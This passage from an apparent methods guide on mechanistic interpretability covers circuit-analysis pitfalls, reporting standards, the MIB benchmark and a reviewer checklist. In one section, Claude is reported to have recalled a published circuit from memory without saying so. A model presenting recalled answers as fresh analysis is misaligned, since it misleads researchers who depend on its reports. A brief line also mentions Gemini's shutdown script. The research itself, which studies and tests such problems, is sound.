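A clear warning sign is that no small set of components accounts for the behaviour. A researcher can check this by plotting faithfulness against circuit size. A circuit that recovers 90% of the logit difference with 5% of the edges is compact enough to be worth explaining, but if it takes 40%, the list of edges is probably too long for anyone to understand. The long list could come from several mechanisms mixed together, so restricting the study to one prompt template may help.

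Sometimes only one step of a circuit is hard to explain. When Wang and colleagues looked for what directs the attention of the S-inhibition heads, they found many components that each contributed a little. They left that step unexplained and reported the rest. The team that studied how a model recalls athletes' sports similarly recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table. Narrowing a claim this way is reasonable if the study didn't set out to explain that step.

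A project should also change course if a simpler explanation fits equally well. Nanda warns beginners against convoluted explanations of simple phenomena, and advises researchers to keep trying to disprove their own conclusions by asking what a boring explanation would be, what flaw in their methods could have produced the result, and how they could test for it.

Suppose a researcher thinks a model closes brackets by tracking how deeply they are nested. A duller explanation is that the model closes a bracket after a certain number of tokens. If both explanations make the same prediction on 95 of 100 prompts, only the other five can distinguish them. The researcher should write more prompts like those five before any further patching. If both explanations still predict the model's behaviour equally well, the researcher should favour the duller one in the report.

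A method that takes less work may also answer the question, as it did for Gemini's shutdown script. Continuing with circuit analysis would then have required a new question, such as how the model represents conflicting instructions.

Nanda's usual order of work limits the time lost to these failures. He starts with quick, unreliable techniques, such as looking at attention patterns, and moves to slower, more rigorous ones as he becomes more confident. A project that fails during the quick stage has taken days instead of months.

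### What to report

Researchers should report how they found the behaviour, how many others they tried, and why they dropped those. Without a success rate, such as Anthropic's estimate of one in four, a reader can't tell whether a clean circuit is typical or the best of fifty attempts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of cherry-picking among the field's common pitfalls and recommends testing on random or complete samples of the data and reporting negative cases.

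Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Detailed reporting of methods might have made the disagreement easier to resolve, though it would not have prevented it.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can matter for IOI in GPT-2 small. The study combined published options for seven settings, including the search method, ablation method, metric and random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers were mainly responsible, like one a company might give regulators.

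Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. The 73.2% rate partly reflects differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found real information, but two competent analysts could still disagree about where in the model a well-studied behaviour happens. The study covers only one model and one task.

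Exclusions can also change a result. Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit's size rejected 0.3% of combinations under one metric and 77.9% under another. Over half the circuits in the final comparison therefore came from the first metric, although the design called for a quarter. Readers need to know how many prompts, settings and failed runs a study excluded, because otherwise an average may mostly reflect which cases were kept.

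The main claim should also state its limits. For IOI, an accurate version would be: "In GPT-2 small, on 15 templates with common one-token names, 26 attention heads recover 87% of the average logit difference when averages replace all other heads and the MLP layers keep running." This is less memorable than "how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects", but it shows other researchers which changes would take them outside the evidence. The claim should also name the exact version of the model. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, most circuit studies examine one model and often a single checkpoint (a saved stage of training).

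Causal claims depend on assumptions that the usual measurements don't test. A patch may change the output through a parallel or normally inactive route, so a large effect doesn't show that the circuit is complete. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) found no sections devoted to such assumptions in the papers it audited. The main audit covered only ten hand-picked papers, so it can't show how common the omission is. Researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the requirement to disclose these assumptions by describing what they observed without claiming to have found the cause.

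### When a case study becomes a standard test

Published circuits are often reused to test new methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to replace the separate tests that researchers tended to create for each new method. The benchmark includes IOI and two-digit arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. It also includes two tasks they had studied little or not at all: simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC collection. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

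Anyone can submit a method, and the benchmark scores it on private prompts. For IOI, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Each prompt has a fixed partner for patching, so the benchmark tests every method on the same task.

One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. At each circuit size, it measures faithfulness from logit differences, on the scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. Mueller and colleagues use two scores because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards matching the full model, including its components that work against the right answer. A method whose circuits had a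 faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would score 1.2 on the first, which is better than the full model's 1, and 0.2 on the second, where 0 is perfect.

The method that did best on average uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Exact patching, which measures each effect by patching every edge separately, didn't always do better. On the second score, it got 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the same task in a Qwen model, where random circuits got 0.72. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

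Methods also did best on the familiar tasks. In the Llama model, the smallest distance from the full model was 0.01 or less on IOI and arithmetic, but 0.18 on the harder science questions. A method tested only on IOI would therefore look better than it is.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a model stores a particular intermediate result, and where. For addition, the hypothesis was that models carry the one. 17 + 25 requires a carry because the units add up to 12, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

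No method was good at finding the carry. Results for the Gemma model were at chance, and the best result for Llama was 65%. For the colour questions, by contrast, the best method found the position of the right answer with 91% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model. Either these models don't carry the one, or they store the carry in a form that the methods can't detect.

Across the tasks, the best results came from a method that uses the hypothesis to learn where in the model to look. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions. The benchmark also extended the original IOI study. When each signal was assigned to whole heads, the best match put the position signal in S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal in 8.10. Using smaller parts of the heads separated the two signals even better.

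A familiar task eventually stops distinguishing between good methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Combining several methods' scores helped, as did discarding edges whose effects changed sign between samples. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, the submitted methods and the strongest existing ones were all 0.02 or 0.03 from the full model. One of the new methods scored 0.02 there and 0.57 on IOI in the Qwen model. The differences in GPT-2 small are too small to help much in choosing a method.

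### Circuits that language models know from memory

Published circuits are even less reliable as tests when a language model does the analysis. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each part of a known circuit does. They gave it 20 prompts, a list of components, and tools to inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and see which words a component promoted. The agent formed hypotheses and designed experiments over several rounds, then grouped components with similar roles. On average, it used the tools 14.2 times per component.

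The researchers tested the agent on six published analyses: IOI in two models, greater-than, acronyms, naming the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own.

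For IOI, Claude may already have known the published circuit. When the researchers asked about it without giving Claude any results or web access, Claude named every published head in five of the classes, though it added two heads to the duplicate-token class that Wang and colleagues hadn't included. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit but got several heads wrong. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, so reading its output would not have revealed the problem. On the box-tracking task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but guessed a similar outline.

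To find out whether the systems used the evidence, the researchers mixed the IOI results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone doesn't explain the performance. The experiment can't show whether, below that level, the systems picked out the real results or filled the gaps from memory.

As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They separately exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends and those that determine what it copies, and used the resulting changes in predictions to measure the distance between heads. Each grouping gets a score from −1 to 1, which is high if heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest.

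For IOI in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and the published groups scored 0.21. On four of the five tasks with scores, groupings that did better on this test also tended to agree more with the published ones. On the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, the two were almost unrelated.

The swap test checks the groups but not the descriptions, so an agent could group heads correctly and still explain them wrongly. It doesn't detect memorisation either, since an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it leaves some of the problems unsolved. A stronger test would use unpublished circuits and check the model's knowledge before showing it any results. Each circuit would lose much of its value as a test once it was published and later models had trained on it.

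### A checklist for reviewers

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so this checklist is meant to help find missing evidence rather than certify a result.

- How did the researchers find this behaviour, and why did they choose it?
- How many other candidates did they try, and why did they drop them?
- How often does the model show the behaviour before any filtering, and what counts as success?
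- Which prompts, settings and failed runs did they exclude?
- Do the results hold for each template and each word, or only on average?
- What information remains in the activations used as replacements?
- Does the circuit do better than random circuits of the same size?
- Do other reasonable settings and repeated searches give a circuit that works in the same way?
- Does the circuit explain the behaviour on other templates and in natural text?
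- For each named component, what result would have shown that the name was wrong?
- Which predictions did the researchers write down before testing them, and did any concern mistakes?
- What is the dullest explanation of the results, and which prompts rule it out?
- Could prompting, a simple classifier or reading the model's output have answered the question?
- Does the main claim specify the model, the prompts and the ablation method?
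- Which level of completion does the evidence reach, and does the abstract claim a higher one?
- If a language model did any of the analysis, could it have known the answer already?
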